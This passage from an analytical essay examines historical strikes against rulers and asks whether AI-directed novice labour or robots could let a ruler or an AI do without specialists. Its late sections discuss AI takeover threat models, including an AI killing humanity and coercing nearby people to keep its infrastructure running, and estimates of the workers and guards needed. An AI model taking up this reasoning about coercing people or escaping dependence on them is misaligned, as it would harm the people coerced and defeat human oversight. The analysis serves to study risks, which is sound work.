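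The speed of the collapse suggests that the strike worked by showing wavering officers that Kapp was not actually governing, since three days was too short to starve his government out. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze cite a study of the Ruhr in which the strike and the workers' militias kept General von Watter, who sympathised with the putsch, from openly joining it. Lüttwitz tried to hold on for another day after Kapp resigned, but his own commanders deserted him.

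### The volunteers who turned the lights back on

Kapp did have replacement workers. In January 1919 an architect and reserve officer named Otto Lummitzsch had suggested forming units of technically trained soldiers to run gas, water and power works during strikes. He reasoned, according to *The Technische Nothilfe in the Weimar Republic*, that guarding a power station achieves nothing if nobody inside can run it. The Berlin unit had 1,100 men by July 1919, too few to deal with several strikes at once, so Lummitzsch added volunteers on call, many of them engineering students. These volunteers became the Technische Nothilfe, or technical emergency corps.

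During the putsch the corps worked in many places, which in practice helped Kapp. The diary of the artist Käthe Kollwitz gives an idea of its reach. On the third day of the strike, the western parts of Berlin had electric light thanks to students and schoolboys, while her own working-class district was completely dark (German History in Documents and Images, *Käthe Kollwitz über den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch (1920)*).

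Volunteers could run a generator to light the government quarter, but this didn't save Kapp because they couldn't make officials obey him or the central bank pay his soldiers. Their work might have been enough for a ruler who needed only the light.

The unions kept striking for political demands after the putsch failed. By 22 March, five days later, the workers' districts had no light or coal, and their only water came from street pumps that were running dry, so the worst of the outage fell on the strikers' own families. Kollwitz's husband, a doctor, was desperate about what the food shortage would do to children. The government later broke most of the promises that had ended the strike, as Schneider recounts, and its troops crushed an armed workers' uprising in the Ruhr.

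The elected governments that followed kept and expanded the emergency corps. During a railway strike in February 1922, it had vital services running across the northern half of the country within days, and by the middle of the decade it had 441,772 members. When a government builds a reserve of substitute workers, even for respectable reasons, whoever next takes over the ministry can use it too.

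### A strike against an elected government

Essential workers can use their veto against elected governments as well as usurpers. In January 1974 a power-sharing executive drawn from an elected assembly began governing Northern Ireland. It included both unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain British, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Many unionists objected, particularly to a planned Council of Ireland, which they saw as a step towards rule from Dublin. On 15 May the Ulster Workers' Council, a loyalist group, began a general strike, and the executive collapsed 13 days later.

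Power cuts began at seven o'clock on the first morning of the Ulster Workers' Council strike, and several large factories had closed by lunchtime, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. The 3,000 men at a mass meeting in the Harland and Wolff shipyard voted to join, but only the power station workers, a much smaller group, could shut down industry in a morning.

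They managed it without their bosses' support. CAIN's *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike* records that on the fourth day many managers and power-station technicians still opposed the strike, and some observers expected it to fail. The same day, the executive's members learned that the army couldn't run the power stations on its own. A week into the strike, Londonderry was reportedly getting electricity for two hours and then going without for six. Lisburn Today's *UWC strike and its effect on theNW 40 years on* reports that the city's gasworks had to stop the next day because nobody had delivered its fuel, an example of how stopping one function can stop others that depend on it.

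The strikers were careful about how much electricity they withheld. When coal ran low, the UWC made a deal with the electricity service so that Ballylumford, the largest power station, would not shut down entirely. The UWC also ran its own scheme for distributing fuel. These measures probably helped the strikers hold out much longer, because a total blackout would have hit the neighbourhoods that supported them.

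On 27 May soldiers took over petrol stations and oil depots. According to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), they moved less oil in the first few hours than the UWC had been moving under its own plan, and power-station workers responded to the takeover by walking out, leaving Ballylumford to its technical staff. Brian Faulkner, the head of the executive, resigned the next day, and the British government went back to governing Northern Ireland directly.

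It is still disputed whether the army was unable or unwilling to replace the power workers. Workers Solidarity's *When British army chiefs refused to obey orders* (1994) claims that army engineers could perhaps have kept some electricity on but didn't try. Workers Solidarity and Workers' Liberty are both political publications arguing a case, so neither settles the dispute. If the claim is right, soldiers influenced the outcome more than the blackouts suggest.

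Intimidation and violence also accompanied the withdrawal of labour. Paramilitaries blocked roads and intimidated people who tried to go to work, and loyalist groups killed 39 civilians during those two weeks, most in bombings in Dublin and Monaghan. The strikers did have real support, since opponents of the power-sharing deal had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British general election that February. But nobody can say how many people stayed home out of conviction rather than fear.

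### Iran's oil workers and the shah's army

In the autumn of 1978, about 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike during the protests against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Production fell from roughly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. Oil paid for most of the state's budget, and the shah reacted quickly. In early November he appointed a general as prime minister, and troops occupied the oil installations, arrested strike leaders and threatened the other strikers with dismissal.

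Forcing Iran's oil workers back to work succeeded at first, and output recovered most of its losses within weeks. That recovery does not fit Fenoaltea's argument that force works badly for jobs that require care, although a few weeks is a short time and the equipment was in good condition. In December the workers walked out again, and by the end of the year Iran was producing less oil than it used at home.

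The government probably didn't run out of money. At around $13 a barrel, losing 4.5 million barrels a day costs about $1.8 billion a month. Iran had more than $10 billion in foreign reserves, enough to cover over five months of such losses, and the shah left on 16 January 1979, well before then. Shortages of heating oil and petrol hurt much sooner than the lost exports. Oil workers had the strongest position of any group of strikers, but workers in banks, customs offices and ministries also went on strike, and millions of people demonstrated.

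Like the UWC, the strikers' side arranged to keep some supplies moving. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, appointed a committee that negotiated with the oil workers to produce enough oil for Iranian homes but none for export. The strikers therefore ran a minimum crew of their own, which supplied the public but denied the shah his income from exports.

The final stage depended on soldiers. By January hundreds were deserting every day. On 9 February air-force technicians known as *homafars*, who serviced aircraft, mutinied at a base in Tehran, and civilians armed themselves from its stores. Two days later the generals declared the army neutral, and the remains of the shah's government collapsed. The *homafars* were both technicians and servicemen, but they mattered that weekend because they fought, not because they had stopped repairing planes.

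### Venezuela replaces half an oil company

An even longer oil stoppage failed in Venezuela. On 2 December 2002 the main business federation and the largest union confederation called a strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Most of the managers and office staff of the state oil company, PDVSA, joined, as did many tanker crews. Within weeks, production fell from around 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand, and drivers were queuing for petrol.

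Chávez had won two presidential elections, so this was another attempt to use the veto against an elected government. He had survived a two-day coup in April 2002 and removed disloyal officers afterwards. Troops now guarded the oil installations for him. PDVSA brought back retired staff and hired contractors, and the government imported petrol. Many manual workers in the oilfields had never left. About 18,000 people, close to half of the workforce, lost their jobs.

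The strike gradually ended in early February. By the spring, output was well above 2 million barrels a day, though the government's figures and outside estimates differed by several hundred thousand. So PDVSA restored most of its production in about three or four months with half its staff gone, much faster than anyone could train that many petroleum engineers.

The economy shrank by more than a quarter in the first three months of 2003 compared with a year earlier, but the state could afford to wait. Losing 2 million barrels a day for 60 days at $25 a barrel would have cost it about $3 billion, and it had more than $10 billion in reserves.

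Production never fully regained its earlier level, and in later years it fell much further. The dismissal of so many experienced people is a likely cause, along with low investment and, later, American sanctions. That would fit a ruler who can get through the holding phase without his specialists but loses output during renewal because they are gone. He may accept that loss. The failed strike also helped the slow seizure that Davidson describes, because it gave Chávez a reason to remove his opponents from the industry that financed the state. A group that tries its veto and loses may never get another chance, because the ruler now knows who took part.

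### How fast can a government replace 11,000 controllers?

The 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers provides one of the best measurements of how quickly a prepared employer can replace specialists. The strike was illegal, and the elected president enforced the law. The dispute was over pay and hours, not who would rule the country.

About 13,000 US air traffic controllers walked out on 3 August 1981. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Air traffic control has almost no buffer, because aircraft in flight need controllers immediately. Even so, about half of scheduled flights operated on the first day, and around three-quarters did within weeks.

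The government had spent months planning for the strike. Supervisors, most of whom had been controllers themselves, went back to directing flights. They worked long weeks alongside controllers who hadn't struck and several hundred military controllers. The aviation authority also reduced the workload by cutting the number of flights and spacing them further apart. It had hoped to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but this took most of a decade.

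So the replacement time for the same group was a few days or nearly ten years, depending on how good a service the employer wanted. This weakens any single figure for replacement time, including those in the earlier tables. The year it takes to train a grid operator, for instance, applies only to a ruler who wants normal staffing.

### Myanmar's generals outlast their civil servants

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and two days later hospital staff began to walk out. Teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and officials followed. By the opposition's count, more than 400,000 of roughly a million public employees eventually joined the Civil Disobedience Movement. Trains stopped, and most private bank branches stayed closed for weeks. By share of the state's workforce, it was one of the largest walkouts of recent times.

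Within weeks the army was suspending large numbers of strikers, and it drove railway workers and their families out of government housing. Soldiers ran some hospitals. For many other services the generals found no replacements and went without. They also accepted a decline in the economy, which the World Bank estimated shrank by 18% that year.

This case differed from Berlin in 1920 in two main ways. The army could pay its soldiers, because it had its own companies and had put its own man in charge of the central bank. It also kept a vital source of income that strikers hardly touched, the offshore gas fields, which needed few workers and were partly run by foreign companies. TotalEnergies, the French operator of the largest field, said in 2021 that if it stopped production, the army might force its local employees to work. It left the country the following year, and other operators kept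 the gas flowing.

Several thousand soldiers and police deserted, mostly one at a time, and no large unit changed sides. Many strikers returned to work as their savings ran out, while others joined the armed groups that later took much of the countryside. The strike helped start a civil war that the generals haven't won, but five years after the coup they were still in power in the main cities.

| Case | Who stopped work | How soon it hurt | Replacement workers | Armed forces |
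|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | 12 million workers and most senior officials | 1 to 2 days | Volunteers restored some electricity | Split, most waiting to see |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power-station workers, shipyards, much of industry | Hours | Army moved fuel, didn't run the power stations | Slow to intervene |
| Iran, 1978–79 | 37,000 oil workers, banks, civil servants | Weeks | Army forced strikers back for about a month | Loyal at first, then deserting |
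| Venezuela, 2002–03 | About 18,000 oil staff, many businesses | Days to weeks | Retired staff, contractors and workers who stayed | Loyal |
| United States, 1981 | 13,000 air traffic controllers | At once | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | Supplied some controllers |
| Myanmar, 2021 | About 400,000 public employees | Days | Few, and many services simply stopped | Loyal |

### What the larger samples show

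Six famous strikes can't show how often such strikes succeed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied resistance more broadly in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, soldiers or police defected on a large scale.

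In an earlier article, from 2008, they reported that nonviolent campaigns with such defections were 46 times as likely to succeed as those without. That has to be a ratio of odds, since no probability can be 46 times as large as another that is already above a few per cent. A rough reconstruction shows what it means. Out of 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeed, and 28 of those have defections. If only one of the 47 failures had them too, the ratio is

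(28 ÷ 25) ÷ (1 ÷ 46) ≈ 52

which is close to the published figure. With two such failures it would be about 25. So the headline number depends heavily on how the researchers classified one or two campaigns. The pattern behind it is sturdier, since campaigns hardly ever failed after large defections. On the same reconstruction, 25 of the 71 campaigns without them also succeeded, or about 35%. Defections help a great deal, but plenty of rulers have fallen without them.

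It's less clear that the defections caused the victories. Singh found in his study of coups that soldiers want to be on the winning side, and soldiers with that motive will desert a ruler who is already falling. Some of the defections in the data were therefore probably caused by the opposition's success.

*Striking It Free?* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2018) also found that civil resistance campaigns did better when trade unions took part. This is plausible because unions bring members, money and a chain of command, and can stop production as well as hold mass protests. But unions are also strongest in countries with more industry and somewhat freer politics, where a ruler may be easier to remove anyway. Statistical controls correct for part of this.

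*Who Revolts?* (2019), by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, examines the social makeup of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Countries became more democratic after movements dominated by industrial workers, while the result for the urban middle classes was weaker and less consistent. The study measures democracy, but a ruler can fall without democracy following, as when Iran's revolution removed the shah and produced another authoritarian state. "Industrial workers" also includes everyone from packers to power-station crews, so the study can't show whether the movements succeeded because of their numbers or because a few members held vital positions.

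None of these data sets records minimum crews, buffers or replacement times, all of which a ruler with machines would want to know.

More recent campaigns have done worse. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and suggested that this was partly because they relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments have also become better at watching and dividing their opponents, so the movements' tactics may not explain all of the decline.

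### Strikers choose their moments

People strike against a ruler when they think they might win, which makes strikes look more powerful than they are. Suppose unions could defeat 30 out of 100 attempts to seize power, and can guess fairly well which ones. They strike in the 40 most promising cases and win 28, a success rate of 70%. They would have won only two of the other 60, or about 3%, though someone who read only the history of the strikes might expect 70% there too.

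In 1933, thirteen years after the Kapp Putsch, the German unions chose not to call a general strike as Hitler consolidated his power. Schneider thinks a strike was no longer realistic. Mass unemployment had weakened the unions, the left was bitterly split, and Hitler had millions of supporters, while Kapp had had a few thousand soldiers. Strikers would also have been easy to replace, because some six million people were out of work.

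Hitler had also come to power differently. Schneider writes that the republic's enemies learned from 1920 to wear it down from inside instead of attacking it openly. Brecht writes that officials could refuse Kapp with a clear conscience in 1920 because he was overthrowing the constitutional president, whereas the president himself appointed Papen and Hitler as chancellor. In a slow executive coup, troops don't march in one Saturday morning, so there is no moment when all workers know it's time to stop work. None of the three successful strikes was against a ruler who had taken over gradually and lawfully and was still popular, so they provide very little evidence about how workers would fare against one.

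Selection can work in the other direction too, since a threat that deters a ruler leaves no strike to count.

### Technicians or soldiers?

In these six cases, strikers never won while the ruler had an army willing to fight for him indefinitely. Chávez and Myanmar's generals had such armies. Kapp had 5,000 men, while the regular army waited to see who would win. The shah's army started out loyal but disintegrated over several months. These cases seem to support the view that soldiers alone decide the outcome.

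Northern Ireland fits this pattern less well. People may disagree about how hard the British army tried, but it didn't mutiny or join the strikers. It did what ministers ordered on 27 May, and the executive fell a day later. The executive had no army of its own and depended on the British government, which could accept the executive's collapse and had much less to lose than a dictator with nowhere to flee. The power-station workers therefore had an easier task than defeating a ruler who was unwilling to give up.

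The more convincing reading is that workers and soldiers affect each other. In Berlin, officers saw from the strike that Kapp couldn't govern, and the central bank's refusal to fund him threatened their men's pay. In Iran, months of strikes and demonstrations kept conscripts on the streets, facing people much like themselves. In both cases, the strikes made it harder for soldiers to stay loyal, and soldiers then withdrew their support. In Myanmar, where the army had its own means of feeding and paying its soldiers, hundreds of thousands of strikers failed to break their loyalty.

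If refusals to work have succeeded mostly by persuading armed people to stand aside, then technicians facing a ruler guarded by loyal machines would lose their usual way of winning, even if he still needed every one of them. They would have to stop something he can't survive without, and keep it stopped. None of the six cases clearly shows strikers winning that way.

### Why some replacements worked

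Governments that replaced strikers relied on people who already had the skill, and hardly ever trained new workers in time. American supervisors had once been air traffic controllers. PDVSA could draw on retired staff, and many of its field workers had stayed. Chinese chipmaker YMTC similarly got through the withdrawal of foreign engineers in 2022 because its own workforce remained. In Northern Ireland, the army had thousands of soldiers available but said too few of them could run a power station.

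So the number of strikers matters less than who stays. PDVSA lost close to half of its staff, and the aviation authority lost a far larger share of its controllers, but both kept enough of the people they needed to keep operating. If PDVSA's field workers had walked out with the managers, as staff and manual workers did together in Iran, the replacements would have had to restart the oilfields as well as the offices. A ruler may be able to do without even the most impressive-looking strikers, such as senior engineers and managers, for a few months if their subordinates know how to run the plant.

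Rulers with money could hold out longer. Chávez's reserves covered the lost exports several times over, and Myanmar's generals had income from gas. The shah had money too, but in December Iranians had no heating oil, and he couldn't easily import it while the ports and customs offices were also on strike. Money helps less when a stoppage spreads across several functions, because each of the usual remedies relies on workers in another function.

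The length of the contest also mattered. Kapp had only a few days to find replacements, and in that time the volunteers restored electric light to half of Berlin. If he had held the loyalty of the army and the ministries for a few months, they might have restored it to the other half too. Venezuela's government had those months and used them to find replacements. In each of the three failed strikes, the employer or ruler could accept a much worse service for longer than the strikers could go without wages.

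## Whether a small crew directed by AI could replace the specialists

Governments that outlasted strikes mostly relied on people who already knew the work. With AI directing the labour, a ruler could use untrained people instead. If an AI could guide them through maintaining a data centre's cooling plant, he might only need people who can do manual work, each with a camera to show the AI the equipment and an earpiece to hear its instructions.

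In a debate with Lee, Cotra imagines a thousand people keeping an AI population running by doing unskilled physical work. The AI watches through cameras on their heads and directs them through earpieces, so it no longer needs specialised chip-plant workers. Lee thinks something similar would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he expects it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't tolerate it.

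Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that a company with superintelligent AI would at first pay millions of people to build things and work in its factories. Many would know nothing about construction, he said, but the AI would watch through their phone cameras and tell them where each part goes.

Cotra and Kokotajlo worry mainly about AI that pursues its own goals. A human ruler with a loyal AI could use the same method, perhaps sooner, because his AI would only have to know the strikers' jobs, not be better than people at everything.

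### How direction weakens a veto

The imaginary site with 200 workers needs four control-room engineers and employs six, so any three of them can stop it by refusing to work. If an AI could guide any adult through the engineers' work, the ruler could recruit from the entire nearest town. In a town with 50,000 adults, at least 49,997 would have to refuse before he had too few. The site would still need four people in its control room, but they would have almost no leverage.

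Guided novices would probably be slower than specialists and fail more often. If a novice takes k times as long over each job, and a share p of attempts succeeds, the ruler needs roughly

people = m × k ÷ p

where m is the minimum crew of specialists. With a crew of 30, novices who take three times as long and succeed six times out of ten, he needs 150 people, which is no great obstacle for someone who controls a state. This only works where a failed attempt costs nothing but time. If a novice ruins a turbine, a hundred more novices won't help.

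AI direction also weakens Fenoaltea's argument that forced labor works badly for jobs that require care, because an AI that knew the job could watch every movement through the same camera it used to give instructions. It still couldn't see how hard someone was pressing on a connector, so a resentful worker could get away with some bad work, though much less than under an ordinary guard.

Replacing specialists with a directed crew would make the ruler depend on the crew's connection to the AI. A blackout could cut phone service, leaving the people he sends to restore the power without instructions. He could prepare for this by keeping a copy of the AI on site with its own generator.

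### From directed workers to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, describes AI-directed labour as the first stage of a much larger change. In this stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time. Robots in fully autonomous factories then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

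They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every organisation like the best firms would triple it, and moving people from desk jobs into manual work would double it again. Together that makes a factor of 12, which they round to about 10. They give no date, but think the increase could in principle happen quite quickly, because it requires better AI but not better machines.

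Multiplying the three factors probably counts some gains twice, since part of the best firms' advantage comes from employing better workers. Those firms also tend to own better equipment, which an earpiece doesn't provide. More importantly, the estimate concerns people who already do the work. After a walkout, the ruler would have to rely on people who have never done the job, and a tenfold gain for experienced welders doesn't show whether novices could weld at all.

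Still, the third factor might help the ruler. If AI has taken over office work, he has plenty of unemployed people to recruit, and he could draft them into factories instead of relying on volunteers. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, published by Forethought, discusses why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in this kind of industrial growth.

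Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories could double the number of robots in about a year. One of their methods compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think AI management could cut that time by a factor of two to four, though building factories quickly adds some cost.

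Their other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each, because it works faster and never stops. It would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the payback time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to a year or less.

Both methods assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they assume an answer to half of the dispute over robots' bodies and brains. The calculation also ignores shortages of raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a slower figure, "on the order of a few years". A ruler with 10,000 robots would need seven doublings to reach 1.28 million, which would take seven years at one doubling a year and 21 years at one every three.

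Denain and Rivière (2026) provide a partial check in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, since they assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even in the lower range, production would double roughly every eight to ten months.

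So the number of humanoids could plausibly double in a year, at least while there are so few of them. A one-year doubling is less plausible for everything else that Davidson and Hadshar's loop has to reproduce, including mines and chip plants. Denain and Rivière found that even humanoids depend on precision gears, whose current supply would limit production to about 500,000 a year. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months.

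By their estimate, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, and people could train for them while the factories were being built. The ruler could therefore use novices directed by AI to build the robots that would replace them. The novices would have leverage until he had enough robots, but he could easily replace any one of them.

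The very small machines hardly matter to this question, because a ruler would have stopped depending on technicians long before getting them. Davidson and Hadshar think, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that the machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

### When novices tried it

The best test so far of whether AI gives novices practical skill is a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that required manual skill, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best language models of the time. Participants worked alone, without a teacher, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

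Only four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference too small to mean anything. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

The trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. Some results suggested that AI helped. On the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also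 got further through nearly every procedure, even when they didn't finish.

A ruler might get around a low success rate by starting with more people. To get 30 who could complete the whole sequence, he could start with about 580 novices and keep those who succeeded. If they only had to complete the cell task, he would need to start with 44. But he would have to wait up to eight weeks to find out who had succeeded, and he would need somewhere for the others to fail safely. Hong and colleagues let people try each task as often as they liked, which nobody could allow in the control room of a working grid.

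The participants were also mostly undergraduates who had volunteered and received pay. Coerced people might do worse.

Another difference between the trial and Cotra's scenario probably matters more. The novices with AI had to decide what to ask a chatbot as they worked, whereas an AI directing them through a head camera would see the work and interrupt. 40% of the novices with AI never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, which suggests that they badly needed to watch someone do the work.

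A system called APEX comes closer to the scenario. It guided novices through an etching process in a cleanroom, using a mixed-reality headset that showed instructions over their view of the equipment. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) reports that these novices performed about as well as an expert within a single session. Novices who had only the equipment manual hadn't finished, or hadn't even started, by the time the expert was done.

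This is impressive, and chip plants use etching too. But a manual is a weaker baseline than the videos that Hong's participants had, and the novices who used the manual might have finished with more time. The novices were also following a known process on working equipment, whereas a chip plant needs its engineers most when an established process starts producing bad wafers.

### Assembly is easier to guide than repair

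Workshop trials also favor fixed routines. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), nine people assembled equipment with a wearable AI assistant. Their average time fell from 542 to 219 seconds, and they made none of the critical errors the assistant was meant to prevent. Nine people is a very small sample, and if they did the unaided round first, practice would account for some of the gain.

*Generative Tutorial* (2026) tested AI-generated visual instructions on 24 people aged 20 to 32, in a prepared laboratory with every procedure fixed beforehand. More than half had already used AI for physical tasks. The study didn't test whether the AI could plan the work itself or adapt when someone departed from the plan. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of AI guidance in repair, where most of the work departs from the plan.

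Emergency medicine offers a rough comparison, with a human expert in place of the AI. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes glasses that let ambulance crews show a distant doctor what they see and receive advice by voice or text. The researchers who developed the glasses didn't measure whether patients did better. Ambulance crews are also trained, so they can follow instructions that an untrained person wouldn't understand.

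Working conditions would make guidance even harder. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists problems that industrial smart glasses have to handle, including noise, gloves, dust, oil, lost connections and outdated or conflicting instructions. The assistant also has to keep its place when someone interrupts the work, and tell a harmless variation from a mistake. Outdated instructions would be especially troublesome after a walkout, because the people who knew which ones to ignore would have left.

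The ruler does have one advantage over an employer, who usually wants workers to retain their training. *WeldAR* (2026), for example, tested 24 novice welders with live guidance and again without it to find out what they had learned. The ruler's welders wouldn't have to learn anything, as long as the guidance stayed on and their welds held.

### What newer models might change

Hong's participants used models from summer 2025, and some of their trouble came from the models' wrong answers. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often recommended the wrong materials. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues also suggest that augmented reality might convey skills that are hard to explain in text. They warn against treating their result as an upper limit on what AI could do.

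A newer model with live video could catch errors that the novice hadn't noticed, so the novice wouldn't have to know what to ask. It couldn't give anyone steady hands, or the strength and nerve to work high on a pylon. It would also need the specialists' tacit knowledge, which chip plants in particular may never have recorded.

The evidence that an AI-directed crew could replace specialists is stronger for jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do than for jobs where the hard part is doing it. Reseating a cable in a data centre takes a few ordinary movements, so an AI that could identify the right cable would have solved most of the problem. Someone repairing a power line after a storm also needs good advice, but has to work safely at height, which takes practice. Nobody has published a comparable trial with this year's best models, so it's impossible to say how far they have changed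 which jobs a crew without specialists could do.

### How many people does AI need now?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI, which would need no people at all. She defines it as AI systems that, with the chips, power, factories and robots behind them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. Lee expects it much later.

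| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Less than 10% |
| Within 20 years | More likely still | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10% to 20% |
| People needed today | Tens of millions | Agrees |
| Could thousands ever do, alongside millions of robots? | Plausibly | No, perhaps millions or far more |

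Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from how much they expect AI research to improve robots. In her post on adequacy and parity in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that AI will match the whole human contribution to AI research within about four years, and that a year later human involvement will slow the research down. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's. The remaining work would mostly be building and installing robots, which Lee expects to take decades.

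Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. Shipments have since more than doubled in a year, which counts a little in Cotra's favour. But Lee is also watching what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them.

Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she said she didn't know the real number. She wants someone to map the whole chain, count how many people could disappear without affecting the AI, and track that count over time. Until someone does, any forecast that the number of people needed will fall to thousands has no measured starting point.

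Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, uses this dependence to argue that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. It would need people to run the grid and to replace its chips, which he says last five to seven years. Much of the knowledge behind those chips exists only in engineers' heads. The AI could try to learn all of it first, but it couldn't be sure it had succeeded without testing itself, and people would notice if it practised running a chip plant. It could also coerce the specialists, but they live all over the world.

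A reader objected that Heninger missed obvious partial remedies because he hadn't imagined himself in the AI's position and tried to solve these problems. For example, Heninger doesn't consider AI-directed labour, which would let the AI coerce whoever was nearby.

Heninger's point about testing applies less to a human ruler, who has much less to hide. A head of government could have novices run a power station for a weekend, with AI directing them through earpieces, and call it preparation for a pandemic. Weimar Germany also built its emergency corps for respectable reasons. The ruler would learn from such an exercise which specialists he could do without, and the specialists would know he had tested whether he could replace them.

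### A ruler can stop far short of zero

A ruler also needs only certain things to keep running while his hold on power is in doubt, with most of the population still alive and working. A rough tally for this period, using the crew sizes estimated earlier and an invented number of sites, shows how much less this requires than AI that can copy itself forever.

| What he keeps running | People |
|---|---|
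| Ten data centres, with 100 people each | 1,000 |
| Twenty gas plants, with 30 each | 600 |
| Grid control rooms | 100 |
| Line crews for priority lines | 2,400 |
| Total | 4,100 |

The total leaves out guards and the people who supply gas, food and water. If he also wanted to keep shops stocked in a country as large as the United States, he might need another 200,000 truck drivers. So he could need thousands of people or hundreds of thousands, depending largely on how much hardship he is willing to impose and how much his supporters will tolerate. Cotra's guess of tens of millions includes people who mine metals and make chips, whose work he can postpone or buy from abroad.

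Cotra told Lee she would want to know when the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. With one guard post for every ten workers and 4.2 guards per post, the ruler could watch all 4,100 workers with about 1,700 guards. At the same ratio, ten million workers would take 4.2 million guards, more than 40 times the full-time staff of the Stasi.
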